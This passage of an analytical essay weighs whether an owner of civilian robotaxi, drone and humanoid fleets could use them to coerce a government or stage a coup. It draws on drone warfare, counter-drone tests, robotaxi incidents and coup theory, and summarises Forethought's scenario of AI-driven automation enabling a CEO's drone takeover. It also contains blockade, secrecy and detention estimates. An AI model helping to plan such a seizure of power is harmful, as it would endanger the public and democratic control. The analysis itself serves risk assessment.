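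Some drones get through even a strong defence. Roughly 300 did so in the November week, and on the night of 28–29 November Ukraine recorded strikes at 27 locations. A Shahed's warhead is large enough to wreck a power station, whereas an unmodified delivery drone carries a parcel, so a leakage rate that would be disastrous in Ukraine might be harmless in Dallas.

The anti-aircraft gunners of Ukraine's 155th Brigade counted 798 aerial targets hit in November 2026, just over one an hour, according to UA.News' *Anti-aircraft gunners from the 155th Brigade struck nearly 800 aerial targets* (2026). Most were small first-person-view drones. The 50 teams in the clearing example would have to stop 1,000 machines an hour. The brigade's total isn't an upper limit, because it might have hit far more if more drones had come within reach, but the example's two hours shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

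### What it costs to stop each machine

A defence can also run out of money or ammunition. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), Steve Feldstein, who studies technology and war, compares missiles costing $500,000 to $1 million with attack drones costing $20,000 to $30,000. A defender who used one missile per drone would spend about 17 to 50 times as much as the attacker. Feldstein says no country could sustain this.

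Cheap interceptor drones reverse the cost ratio. Ukraine's interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed 60 per cent of the time, so it needs an average of 1.7 to destroy one attacking drone. That comes to about $5,000 to $8,300, well below the price of the attacking drone. In the blog post *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, Vernon (2025) argues that slow attack drones lose most of their value once the other side adapts in this way, though they can still overwhelm a defence for a short time.

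The cost ratio favours the state even more against a civilian fleet on the ground. A robotaxi costs tens of thousands of dollars, and police can disable it with a reusable spike strip. But the outcome of a fight that lasts an afternoon depends on what the defenders already have with them. If a city owned 100 interceptors with a 60 per cent success rate, it could expect to stop about 60 drones, and money for more interceptors would not help until they arrived.

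### Tests against groups of drones

High-power microwave weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that large numbers of drones would overwhelm a few defenders, because one pulse can disable every drone in the beam. In April 2025 the British government announced that its army had used a radio-wave weapon against several drones at once, with nearly instant effect (Ruitenberg (2025), *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*).

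The test in which Epirus disabled 49 drones with one pulse took place that August at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. Axios was the only news outlet present, and its article *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) describes a two-hour demonstration for military observers from the United States and other countries. The 49 quadcopters were the largest group the weapon had faced. At that rate, 41 pulses would disable 2,000 drones, but only if the drones flew into range in groups of 49.

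A prototype based on the same weapon brought down all 12 drones in a demonstration for the US defence secretary in June 2026, according to Scoles in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*. The results of all three demonstrations are impressive, but each was a planned event in which every drone in the air was a target.

Real defenders would also waste time on harmless objects. In February 2026, US border officers near Fort Bliss in Texas fired a laser at what they took for a threatening drone. Scoles reports it might have been a party balloon. The FAA, which had not known about the firing, closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. In the clearing formula, every harmless object that defenders mistake for part of the fleet adds one to N.

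Few places have these weapons yet. In October 2026 the Pentagon chose three lasers and Epirus's microwave weapon for a pilot programme at a few American bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). The year-long programme will measure how well the weapons work and what they cost to run. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads it, doubts calculations that count only the price of each shot, and mentioned a system that costs $6 million. If such a weapon brought down 100 drones over its lifetime, its purchase price would work out at $60,000 per drone, not counting electricity, crew or repairs.

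### Many machines or a swarm

So far the machines have acted separately. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the same number of machines would be far more dangerous if they cooperated. In *Unleash the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) distinguishes a swarm from a deluge, which overwhelms defenders only by its size. The machines in a swarm adjust their movements to one another and to what the defenders do, like wolves hunting in a pack.

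One of his examples is the London riots of 2011. Rioters used BlackBerry phones to tell each other where the police barricades were, then scattered and gathered again somewhere else. The police had more training and equipment, but the rioters had better information about what was happening and didn't need anyone's permission to move.

Coordination would let a fleet of drones cover more targets. If 500 drones each pick one of 500 targets at random, many will pick the same ones, leaving about 184 targets with no drone. Coordinated drones could divide the targets among themselves so that each target has one. Coordination would also help the fleet arrive together, which is an advantage under Lanchester's square law.

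There is little sign of this kind of cooperation in combat. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, but people steered most of them remotely and the drones did not really work together. He expects swarming to develop over several decades. Bateman and Feldstein likewise say that one pilot usually flies one drone in the war. Feldstein recalls that in an earlier year only about 10,000 of some 2.4 million drones used AI.

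Coordination among machines has gone further in exercises than in combat. In 2014, the US Navy had a group of small boats escort a ship on the James River in Virginia. In 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small drones over California, which flew in formation and closed the gaps when some dropped out. In a mock town at Fort Campbell in 2021, one person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. These trials show that machines can coordinate when nobody is attacking them, which is easier than coordinating under fire.

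Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, would not count the Fort Campbell trial as swarming, because they exclude any group that relies on one controller or a lead drone. Their definition requires the machines to keep a shared picture of the situation and decide together, even when some fail and the link to headquarters is down. They had seen no true drone swarm anywhere. Emma Bates runs a company that sells software for this kind of coordination, so she has a reason to define swarming strictly, but the weakness they point out in centrally controlled groups is real.

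Civilian fleets already have some central coordination, and in this respect a robotaxi fleet is better organised than most of the drones in Ukraine. A robotaxi company's servers track every car, send one to each passenger and can redirect the rest around a closed street. The same software could send 500 cars to 500 different places.

The cars cooperate much less. In the summer of 2024, people living beside a San Francisco car park complained that Waymos were honking at each other through the night. The software honked when any vehicle reversed too close, and Waymo changed it to make an exception for its own cars only after the complaints. Delivery drones do share their planned routes, but they do so to avoid each other. That same summer, the FAA allowed Zipline and Wing to fly in the same airspace around Dallas by exchanging flight plans.

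An owner would therefore start with good dispatching software but little or no software for coordinating the machines against an opponent. Dispatchers could do some of this coordination by watching the cars' cameras and sending new destinations. This would be slower than a true swarm but might be fast enough against police in patrol cars. It would work only while the servers were running and the cars had a connection. If the government disconnected the fleet's SIM cards, a car that reached a blocked street could not signal the others to take another route.

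## What wars show about converted commercial machines

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the Ukraine war, even though they hardly cooperate with one another. The first small attack drones came from hobbyists' camera and racing models, which lifted little more than a camera, had no armour, flew for about half an hour and relied on a radio link that an army could jam. A sceptic could have dismissed them in 2021 for any of these reasons, so their success in war is the strongest evidence against the sceptical argument. But drones were only one part of what each armed force used, and a delivery company would lack most of the rest.

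### Mosul

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was the first to bomb its enemies from consumer drones on a large scale. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes how a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it in October 2016. The group also modified quadcopters to drop small explosives. By the spring of 2017, while Iraqi forces were fighting to retake Mosul, it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 of these attacks a month across Iraq and Syria.

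General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled a day early that year when about 70 modified consumer drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance. American and allied aircraft controlled the sky above the drones, but the troops below had only small arms to use against them and, for a short time, did not easily defeat them.

The drones killed few people, though. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen. If the peak rate lasted three months, there were 180 to 300 attacks, or very roughly 15 to 25 for each death. The number of wounded is much less certain. Rassler reports dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, which would reach 100 within ten days.

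Rassler attributes the scale of the campaign largely to the organisation behind it. The Islamic State held cities and military bases for years, which gave it factories, machine tools and captured explosives. Its pilots filled in standard forms before and after each flight, some dating from 2015, well over a year before the campaign peaked. Its buyers obtained drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers ran part of this trade through computer and electronics firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain.

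In December 2015 an American air strike killed one of the brothers, and police in Britain, Bangladesh and the United States arrested people connected with them. The bombing campaign still peaked more than a year later. Breaking up one supply network did not prevent it, and the group probably had others.

The campaign collapsed along with the organisation. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017, and in September observers reported only seven Islamic State drones. Better counter-drone equipment had also arrived by then, so the loss of territory may not explain the whole decline. *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), an assessment by the risk consultancy RANE, had already warned against assuming that the group could repeat abroad what it did in territory it controlled. A company in a working democracy would be in a similar position, because it would have no territory closed to the police.

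### Quadcopters in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have used two kinds of small commercial drone. Soldiers use camera drones such as the DJI Mavic, with little alteration, to find targets and see where shells land. First-person-view drones began as racing models, and soldiers turned them into weapons by adding explosives and flying them into targets. CNAS, an American defence think tank, says Ukraine pioneered this use and Russia soon copied it.

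Most estimates attribute 60 to 80 per cent of casualties in the Ukraine war to drones. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) cites a Latvian intelligence agency's estimate of 70 to 80 per cent of those killed and injured on both sides. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, gives about 80 per cent, as does the Kyiv Independent (2026). A former fighter who is sceptical about first-person-view drones wrote in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, that the common claim of 60 to 70 per cent was "probably broadly accurate". Molloy also attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses to drones, and Jack Watling's estimate for equipment, quoted by RUSI, is two-thirds.

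Several of these figures may come from the same Ukrainian officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Drones also probably get too much credit, because their crews film their hits, whereas a gunner may never learn what a shell did. If a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then burns it, the drone crew has video to support its claim. The drones' share also depends on what other weapons were available. Molloy points out that Ukraine relied on drones partly because it ran short of artillery shells. With more shells, the drones' share would have been lower even if they had killed just as many people.

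Drones can cause a high share of casualties even if each one is unlikely to succeed. According to Molloy, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Forces News' *Drone kills* (2026) reports that Ukraine's commander wants his drone forces to inflict up to 50,000 Russian casualties a month by the end of 2026. Even if they reached 50,000 with no more drones than in 2025, they would use at least four drones per casualty.

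The armies also lose their scouting drones quickly. A RUSI study of the first months of the war, apparently quoted by a user of the forum Secret Projects, found that about 90 per cent of Ukraine's drones had been lost and that quadcopters lasted around three flights on average. That implies a one-in-three chance of loss on each flight, so of 1,000 drones flying once a day, about 130 would be left after five days.

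Ukraine could bear these losses because it kept building replacements. Molloy reports that seven companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million. The armies also needed people. According to Forces News, Ukrainian intelligence counted 80,000 Russian soldiers in drone units at the start of 2026 and believed Moscow planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year. A delivery company has only enough remote pilots to supervise aircraft that fly themselves, so if converted drones needed one pilot each, most of the fleet would stay on the ground.

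Ukraine used 200,000 drones a month, a rate at which a company with 10,000 would run out in a day and a half. But Ukraine was defending a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres, so it used only five or six drones per kilometre per day. An owner attacking one district for one afternoon could concentrate far more drones there than either army usually has over a stretch of trenches, and high losses would matter much less because the owner would need the fleet only once.

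Drones have not won the war, and the Latvian agency thinks that they make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. Russian troops still needed large numbers of soldiers and conventional weapons to advance around Pokrovsk, even after a long campaign of drone strikes on Ukrainian supply routes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. Steve Feldstein argues that drones have let Ukraine hold its line despite a shortage of experienced infantry (Bateman and Feldstein). Converted drones would therefore be more useful to an owner defending a headquarters than to one trying to occupy a ministry.

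### Armed groups in Myanmar and Sudan

Armed groups without a state's resources have also used converted drones successfully. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government adapted commercial and agricultural drones to drop explosives. They used them in an offensive that began in October 2023 and captured dozens of army posts in the north. Thousands of infantry also took part and occupied the posts. The army later bought its own commercial drones and jammers, which took away much of the groups' advantage.

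Sudan is a weaker comparison, although writers often cite it as an example of a force outside the regular army using drones. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, used Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones in the fighting for El Fasher. It also struck Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from any area it held. Feldstein says that the United Arab Emirates supplied the group's drones, which the Emirates deny. The Wing Loong II is a large military aircraft, so the case shows what a foreign sponsor can provide but little about converting a civilian fleet.

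| Case | What the drones supplied | What the organisation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | A view from above and a cheap way to drop small explosives | Territory, workshops, explosives, trained pilots, buyers abroad |
| Ukraine | Most of the scouting and precise strikes at low cost | Hundreds of manufacturers, tens of thousands of crew members, explosives, infantry and artillery |
| Myanmar's armed groups | Air attacks without an air force | Workshops, explosives and infantry to take the posts |
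| Rapid Support Forces | Strikes over long distances | A foreign sponsor, crews and a large ground force |

*On the Horizon*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that developments in Ukraine keep making it easier for such groups to use drones in larger numbers and over longer distances. That is plausible for the aircraft and their software, which get cheaper every year, but explosives and infantry do not get cheaper in the same way.

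### Robot dogs, ground vehicles and Phantom

The evidence on ground machines is much thinner, and a large part of it comes from demonstrations. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at an exercise in Cambodia, and American forces have tested similar machines. In Ukraine, soldiers have tried unarmed robot dogs for scouting. There appear to be no reliable reports of an armed one hitting anyone in combat. Firing at a target on a range shows that a robot's frame can carry a gun and absorb the recoil, but not that the robot can find a hidden enemy or survive if the enemy finds it first.

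Ukraine's wheeled and tracked vehicles carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to the defence minister, quoted in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). That is about 225 a day, compared with up to 9,000 drones launched daily. The missions include carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. One vehicle brought out a soldier whose knee a drone had shattered.

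Some of the vehicles carry weapons. In late January three wounded Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed one, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a *Time* report reprinted by the Ugandan magazine *The Independent*. The incident shows that a machine can coerce people without a soldier beside it, at least when they are already defeated and believe it will shoot. But most of these vehicles were built for the war, and people usually steer them, so they are poor evidence about converted taxis, which would be faster and could drive themselves but would get stuck in shell holes.

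Phantom, the humanoid that Foundation Future Industries sent to Ukraine, is the closest existing machine to a robot soldier. *Time*'s reporter saw it hold a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle at the company's headquarters, and also saw Phantoms collapse more than once. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder, says the aim is for the robot to use any weapon a human can. However, the two sent to Ukraine were initially there to support reconnaissance, and mostly did logistical work. The Pentagon is interested enough to have signed $24 million in research contracts with the company, but those contracts don't establish that the robot can fight.

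Foundation's production claims need the same caution. Chief executive Sankaet Pathak told Koetsier in late 2025 (*Terminator?*) that the company would finish the year with more than 40 robots and had "a decent shot" at 10,000 the next year. By spring 2026 the company described 30,000 a year as an eventual goal. Pathak also said that Phantoms in a car factory worked three shifts a day, then explained that they were plugged into the mains. Phantom weighs 80 kg and officially carries 20 kg, about the same load as Figure's robot, so a robot designed for soldiering still has the limits of household and factory models.

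Colby Adcock, who runs a military AI software company and sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure, told *Time* that humanoids were "probably a couple years out" from combat. He has a commercial interest in both companies, so his estimate is more likely to be too early than too late.

Chinese military writers have criticised the idea on other grounds. In July 2025 three of them warned in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that using humanoids in large numbers could cause "indiscriminate killings" and accidental deaths, and create legal and moral problems. Keay (2025), in *Deeper dive into Optimus and China/US policy for robotics and humanoids*, summarises the article from Indian and British press reports, so some of its reasoning may be missing. These risks give a law-abiding army a reason to hold back. They are less likely to deter an owner who has already decided to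 break the law, and a robot that can't tell a soldier from a passer-by is still dangerous to both.

| Machine | Demonstrations and company claims | Recorded use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robot dogs | Carry and fire rifles in tests and exercises | Unarmed scouting |
| Ukraine's ground vehicles | – | Thousands of supply and evacuation missions a month, some armed attacks |
| Phantom | Holds guns, and may train to place explosives on doors | Two robots, mostly moving supplies |

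### How fast a company could convert its fleet

Ukraine and Russia took about a year to make racing drones central to their armies. The Institute for the Study of War says the drones were first used at the front in late 2022 and had become indispensable by 2023. Both governments were at war, paid for the work and had no need to hide it from their own police. A company would have to do the work in secret, which would be much harder than doing it quickly.

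The danger of discovery depends on how much human work the conversion takes. If each person involved has a probability q of alerting the authorities in any month, independently of the others, the chance that the project stays secret is

S = (1 − q)^M

where M is the total number of months that people work on it. Suppose a company wants to convert 10,000 drones and each takes four hours. That is 40,000 hours, or 250 months of work at 160 hours a month. If q is 1 per cent, S is about 8 per cent.

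Hiring more people would not make secrecy more likely. A team of 100 would need two and a half months and a team of 1,000 about a week, but M, the total number of person-months, is 250 in both cases. The owner could improve the odds by deceiving the staff. If they believed they were filling a government order, and q, the chance of a leak per person-month, fell to 0.1 per cent, the chance of secrecy would rise to 78 per cent. Some of the Islamic State's suppliers may not have known who their customer was either.

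Robots would change the result far more. If they did nearly all the work and people did only five months of it, the chance of secrecy would be 95 per cent even with q at 1 per cent. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day could finish in two days. No existing humanoid could do this work reliably, and the numbers are invented. But the example shows why automation matters more to a secret conversion than the size of the fleet.

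The formula counts only people who talk, but a conversion also leaves physical traces. Arming ten thousand drones with one kilogram of explosive each would take ten tonnes, and anyone who buys or stores explosives in the United States needs a federal licence or permit and has to keep records. Somebody would have to test the converted machines, and explosions attract attention. Customers would notice if their deliveries stopped. RethinkX's software update could avoid these problems only if it left the hardware unchanged.

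The Islamic State had to set up front companies to buy drones and electronic parts, but a drone company orders motors and batteries by the thousand every month, so its purchases would reveal little about any plan to convert its drones into weapons. Inspectors who wanted early warning would learn more from explosives, test sites and unexplained changes to the aircraft than from the number of drones the company owned.

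### Forethought's scenario

Forethought accepts that building a military force today is slow and visible because it takes many people a long time. It argues that AI far more advanced than present systems could remove both obstacles.

1. A company's AI takes over the work of developing better AI, and progress speeds up.
2. The AI replaces the company's own employees, at first in office work and later in physical work, and invents years' worth of new technology in months.
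3. The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots.
4. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly.
5. The chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which "neutralise" the main military and government officials.
6. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital and suppress opposition.

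This scenario depends on whether robots can make weapons. The civilian fleet never fights, so evidence that household robots fall over or delivery drones carry little is not relevant. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production, though it adds that robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Stanford researchers found AI-powered robots still failed nine out of ten everyday tasks. It also reports that all American makers together sold fewer than 500 humanoids in 2025, while two Chinese firms sold more than 5,000 each.

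The scenario also assumes that nobody else has comparable AI, and this assumption is at least as important as the robots. Forethought itself says that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could hold it in check. A government with an equally good system might detect the build-up or produce defences just as quickly.

Physical supplies are another obstacle. China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and even a highly intelligent AI could not make magnets without materials. But a company that already built robots by the million would have large stocks. Controlling explosives would be more effective, unless the AI designed a weapon that did not need them.

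The government in step 4 also has strong reason to watch the company closely, since the two are already in open conflict. Forethought answers that the factories would be legal and familiar until the day they changed products. This is a serious answer because inspectors would have to judge what a flexible factory might make next week, rather than what it was making when they visited. But the drones would be new weapons in their first battle. Molloy found that both sides in Ukraine had to adapt their drones within weeks as the enemy responded, and a company could not rehearse that against a real army without revealing its plans.

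Step 6 is the least convincing. Killing officials would not make the surviving officers and civil servants obey. Forethought replies that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they kept other forces from intervening. Small drones could perhaps hold off other forces in one city for a few days. If watching one place constantly takes five drones, as in the earlier hovering example, 5,000 drones could cover about 1,000 places in the capital, with none left for the rest of the country.

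Forethought recommends that once AI-enabled weapons development becomes powerful enough, nobody, least of all private companies, should pursue it without substantial government oversight. Inspections would work best if they began while people still did most of the work, because inspectors could question them. Once a factory has hardly any employees, inspectors would need access to its computers and stores.

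### What conversion removes

A consumer quadcopter is a weak weapon out of the box, but much of that weakness comes from how its maker configured it, and the wars show that people can change the configuration cheaply. A converted drone can be dangerous with the same small payload, because it needs very little explosive if it can place it accurately. Fibre-optic cable or automatic guidance makes the drone less dependent on radio, and its route is no longer predictable once a pilot or new software chooses it.

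Other weaknesses remain because they come from physics. The drones in Ukraine still break easily, can't fly for long and struggle in bad weather. Armies make up for this by launching more of them. A converted drone can stop soldiers from crossing a street, but it can't search a building, guard prisoners or persuade an official to sign an order. Humanoids might one day do some of these jobs, but Phantom's two-robot trial did not show that they can yet.

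Conversion also adds weaknesses. A converted delivery drone needs explosives, secure storage for them, people who can handle them safely and often a trained pilot. The police can search for the explosives or arrest the people involved, and their best chance of stopping an attack is likely to be before the first drone takes off.

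## Tasks that do not require winning a fight

An owner who does not modify his machines needs no explosives or workshops, so police have less to find. He might want things from the fleet that involve no fighting, even though the machines would lose almost any fight and the sceptic concludes, in the seventh step, that they give him no power to make others comply.

The table compares six tasks. The durations are rough estimates, based on the machines' endurance, for a case where police respond but the army does not.

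| Task | Unmodified | Reprogrammed | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a road | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Minutes for one street, hours for a district | Tow trucks, officers driving the cars away, heavy vehicles pushing them aside |
| Watching a place | Robotaxis and drones | The same, plus humanoids already inside | Days for a parked car, about 16 minutes per flight for a hovering drone | Closing the street, or cutting the machine's connection |
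| Delaying a response | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Minutes for each emergency vehicle | Another route |
| Entering a building | Humanoids that work there | The same, in rooms they should not enter | A few hours per charge | A locked door or two officers |
| Detaining people | None | Robotaxis with passengers aboard, humanoids if people fear them | Up to a few hours | A lorry across the road, or a hard push |
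| Holding a district for a week | None | None | A day or two at most | Heavy vehicles, a power cut, arrests of the staff |

Ordinary dispatching can bring many unmodified robotaxis to one place, though they have no instruction to obstruct anyone. In 2025 the programmer Riley Walz got about 50 people in San Francisco to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at once. The cars came, waited about ten minutes and left. An owner who controlled the dispatching could tell them to stay.

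### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

Robotaxis already obstruct the emergency services by accident. On 1 March 2026, a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, left four people dead, including the gunman. According to The Austin Chronicle, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The ambulance driver had to reverse out and take another route. An official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said the problem did not significantly affect patients. One report listed by the AI Incident Database says as many as five Waymos got in the way that night.

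A Waymo also delayed emergency crews for over three minutes at a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, while a remote employee asked an officer for identification. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), the source for this account, is an AI-generated summary, so the details may be wrong.

Some of these delays result from the cars' caution. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said fire engines have ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that detected the siren and stopped where it was (ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026)). Crews drive around the car if there is room. They can also scan a code on it to report the problem, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

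The official counts measure different things. Elias's department has 31 internal reports of robotaxi incidents, though he did not say what period they cover. Older memos from the same department record at least 68 cases, according to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, but these include behaviour that crews merely found disconcerting. Austin logged 73 complaints about robotaxis between July 2023 and December 2024. Fire and police officials made 31 of them, or about two a month (Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024)). In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator wrote to robotaxi developers that it saw a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, but it gave no number (NHTSA (2026)).

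A fleet can also use up responders' time without blocking anyone. Robotaxi companies call 911 when a passenger does not respond, usually because they have fallen asleep. Such calls led to nearly 100 welfare checks in Austin, according to the OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026), another AI-generated summary.

These cases show that one stationary car can delay an ambulance by several minutes. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate blockade, because the drivers usually found a way round and the company was trying to help.

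### How long a blockade would last

The closest thing to a large blockade happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic afterwards (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). A long line of them blocked a connecting road in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of battery (Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026)). Tow trucks could not get through the jam, so removing some cars took three to four hours (CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*).

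The robotaxis did not cause all of this. Uber blamed Waymo in an email to the city, but the two companies compete for passengers. A city supervisor who wants to keep robotaxis off the streets during major events called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things", and Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures. But Waymo was cooperating, which a hostile company would not do. It had reduced its service near the waterfront and sent a representative to the city's emergency centre, according to Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*.

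Police don't always need a tow truck to move a robotaxi, because Waymo lets emergency workers switch off a car's driving system and move it themselves. During the San Francisco power cut, police helped to clear Waymos from at least four junctions, in some cases by moving the cars themselves (Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*). A hostile owner could try to disable that option with new software. If that worked, police could push empty cars aside with armoured trucks or bulldozers, which would damage the cars but save a lot of time.

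The next table applies the earlier clearing-time formula to each method. The numbers of crews and the minutes per car are assumptions.

| Cars | Ten tow trucks, 45 minutes per car | Twenty officers driving cars away, 10 minutes each | Five heavy vehicles, 3 minutes per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 75 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |

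The time needed to tow robotaxis away grows in proportion to their number only if crews can reach all of them. If 100 robotaxis stand nose to tail in a narrow street, tow trucks can work only at the two ends. Clearing the street would take more than 37 hours, even if the city owned 50 trucks. Ordinary drivers trapped behind the robotaxis lengthen the delay, as they did on 4 July.

Police do not have to clear every street, though. If 40 four-lane streets led into a district, a fleet owner would need 160 cars to close them all, about a sixth of the roughly 1,000 that Lautier says Waymo has in the Bay Area. One armoured truck could reopen a street in 12 minutes, and officers could walk between the cars immediately. A blockade would therefore stop ordinary traffic for hours but delay determined police for perhaps 15 minutes, which might be long enough to destroy records or let someone escape.

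The owner could gain time by blaming the first blockade on a software fault, and after so many real faults people might believe him. But he couldn't then use the blockade to make a demand, because a mayor who thinks the cars have broken down has no reason to give in. To make the city drop an investigation, for example, he would have to admit that the blockade was deliberate and threaten another one, which would give police grounds to arrest him.

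### Watching, entering and detaining

Watching a place is the easiest of the six tasks. A robotaxi's cameras record the street as part of normal driving, and a parked taxi looks the same whether or not its owner is using it to watch a police station. The company also controls the recordings. After two men attacked a Waymo in May 2026 with a passenger trapped inside, Waymo refused the passenger's request for the video (Barmann 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). An owner whose cars filmed police vans leaving for his headquarters would gain several minutes' warning. None of the sceptic's five premises rules this out, although the images would arrive too late if the government had already disconnected the car.

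Buildings are much harder because a robotaxi can't climb steps and a delivery drone can't open a door. A humanoid that cleans offices or carries boxes might already be inside, with permission to use the lifts. If reprogrammed, it could film documents or stand in a corridor for a few hours, but it could not force a locked door or stop two guards from pushing it over. Humanoids are also still so rare that few ministries are likely to have one.

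Robotaxis are better than humanoids at detaining people, because their passengers get in voluntarily. The passenger in the May attack was stuck for about ten minutes, although the men outside, rather than the car, kept him from leaving. A reprogrammed car could keep driving. Most cars have an inside handle that works without the car's computer, so passengers could get out whenever traffic or a roadblock stopped the car. Until then they would be hostages, and hostages can give an owner coercive power even if he could never win a fight. Holding them would also turn a dispute with a company into a mass kidnapping, and the government would respond to it as one.

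Prosecutors charged protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 with false imprisonment, because drivers could not leave the traffic jam (Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*). But drivers in a traffic jam can still abandon their cars and walk. Unarmed humanoids would not hold people much better, since anyone who was not afraid of the robots could outwalk them or push past.

### Holding a district for a week

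To hold a district, a force has to control who enters and deal with people who disobey, day and night. The machines are badly suited to this. A drone that hovers for 16 minutes would need 630 flights to watch one spot for a week. Humanoids could keep guarding a building that had its own generator, but they could not search pedestrians or arrest anyone. Parked robotaxis can obstruct traffic for days but cannot control people on foot.

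The best precedent for the owner is a protest in Ottawa. In late January 2022, opponents of Canada's vaccine rules parked hundreds of lorries in the streets around parliament and stayed for about three weeks. Many towing firms refused to help the police until the government used emergency powers to compel them. Police eventually cleared the streets with reinforcements from other parts of the country. Unarmed vehicles can evidently occupy the centre of a capital much longer than the clearing-time formula predicts.

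However, people were living in those lorries, some with their children. This made officers reluctant to use force, and the protesters could argue, organise supplies and attract supporters. Police would have little reason to be gentle with rows of empty taxis. The lorries also disrupted the city without giving their drivers control of it. Parliament largely went on sitting, and the federal government kept its vaccine rules during the protest.

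### What a coup needs

Seizing a government may not require holding territory. In *Coup d'État* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak describes a coup as using a small part of the state to take control of the rest. The plotters isolate or win over the military units close enough to intervene. They arrest a few leaders and occupy a few sites, such as the broadcasting station, the main government offices and the roads into the capital. The civil service then continues to work under the new government.

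Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers side with whoever seems to have won already, and he places much less weight on the sites themselves. He thinks a radio station matters because a broadcast reaches every unit at once, so each officer knows that the others have heard it too. In his data, coup attempts led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ranks, which fits his theory because a general can make a claim of victory more believable.

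If controlling the sites on Luttwak's list is what matters, a robotaxi fleet that could close the roads into a capital would do part of the plotters' work. If Singh is right, closing the roads would help only if soldiers took it as a sign that the plotters were winning. Soldiers who saw only taxis probably would not.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 supports Singh's argument. Soldiers closed a bridge over the Bosphorus and made a presenter at the state broadcaster read out their statement, so they held several of the sites Luttwak describes. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private television channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Crowds came out, senior commanders condemned the coup, and many of the rebel soldiers had surrendered by morning.

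### Davidson's 10,000 drones

Forethought claims that a few battalions can be enough for a coup. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Tom Davidson for the smallest set of robots that could stage one, he suggested "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones".

He reasoned that plotters do not have to defeat the whole military. Plotters in past coups have taken symbolic targets, arrested the politicians in power and kept other units from acting. The drones would seize the main targets and intimidate the most important people, while an AI highly skilled in political strategy would build alliances and make the force look stronger than it was.

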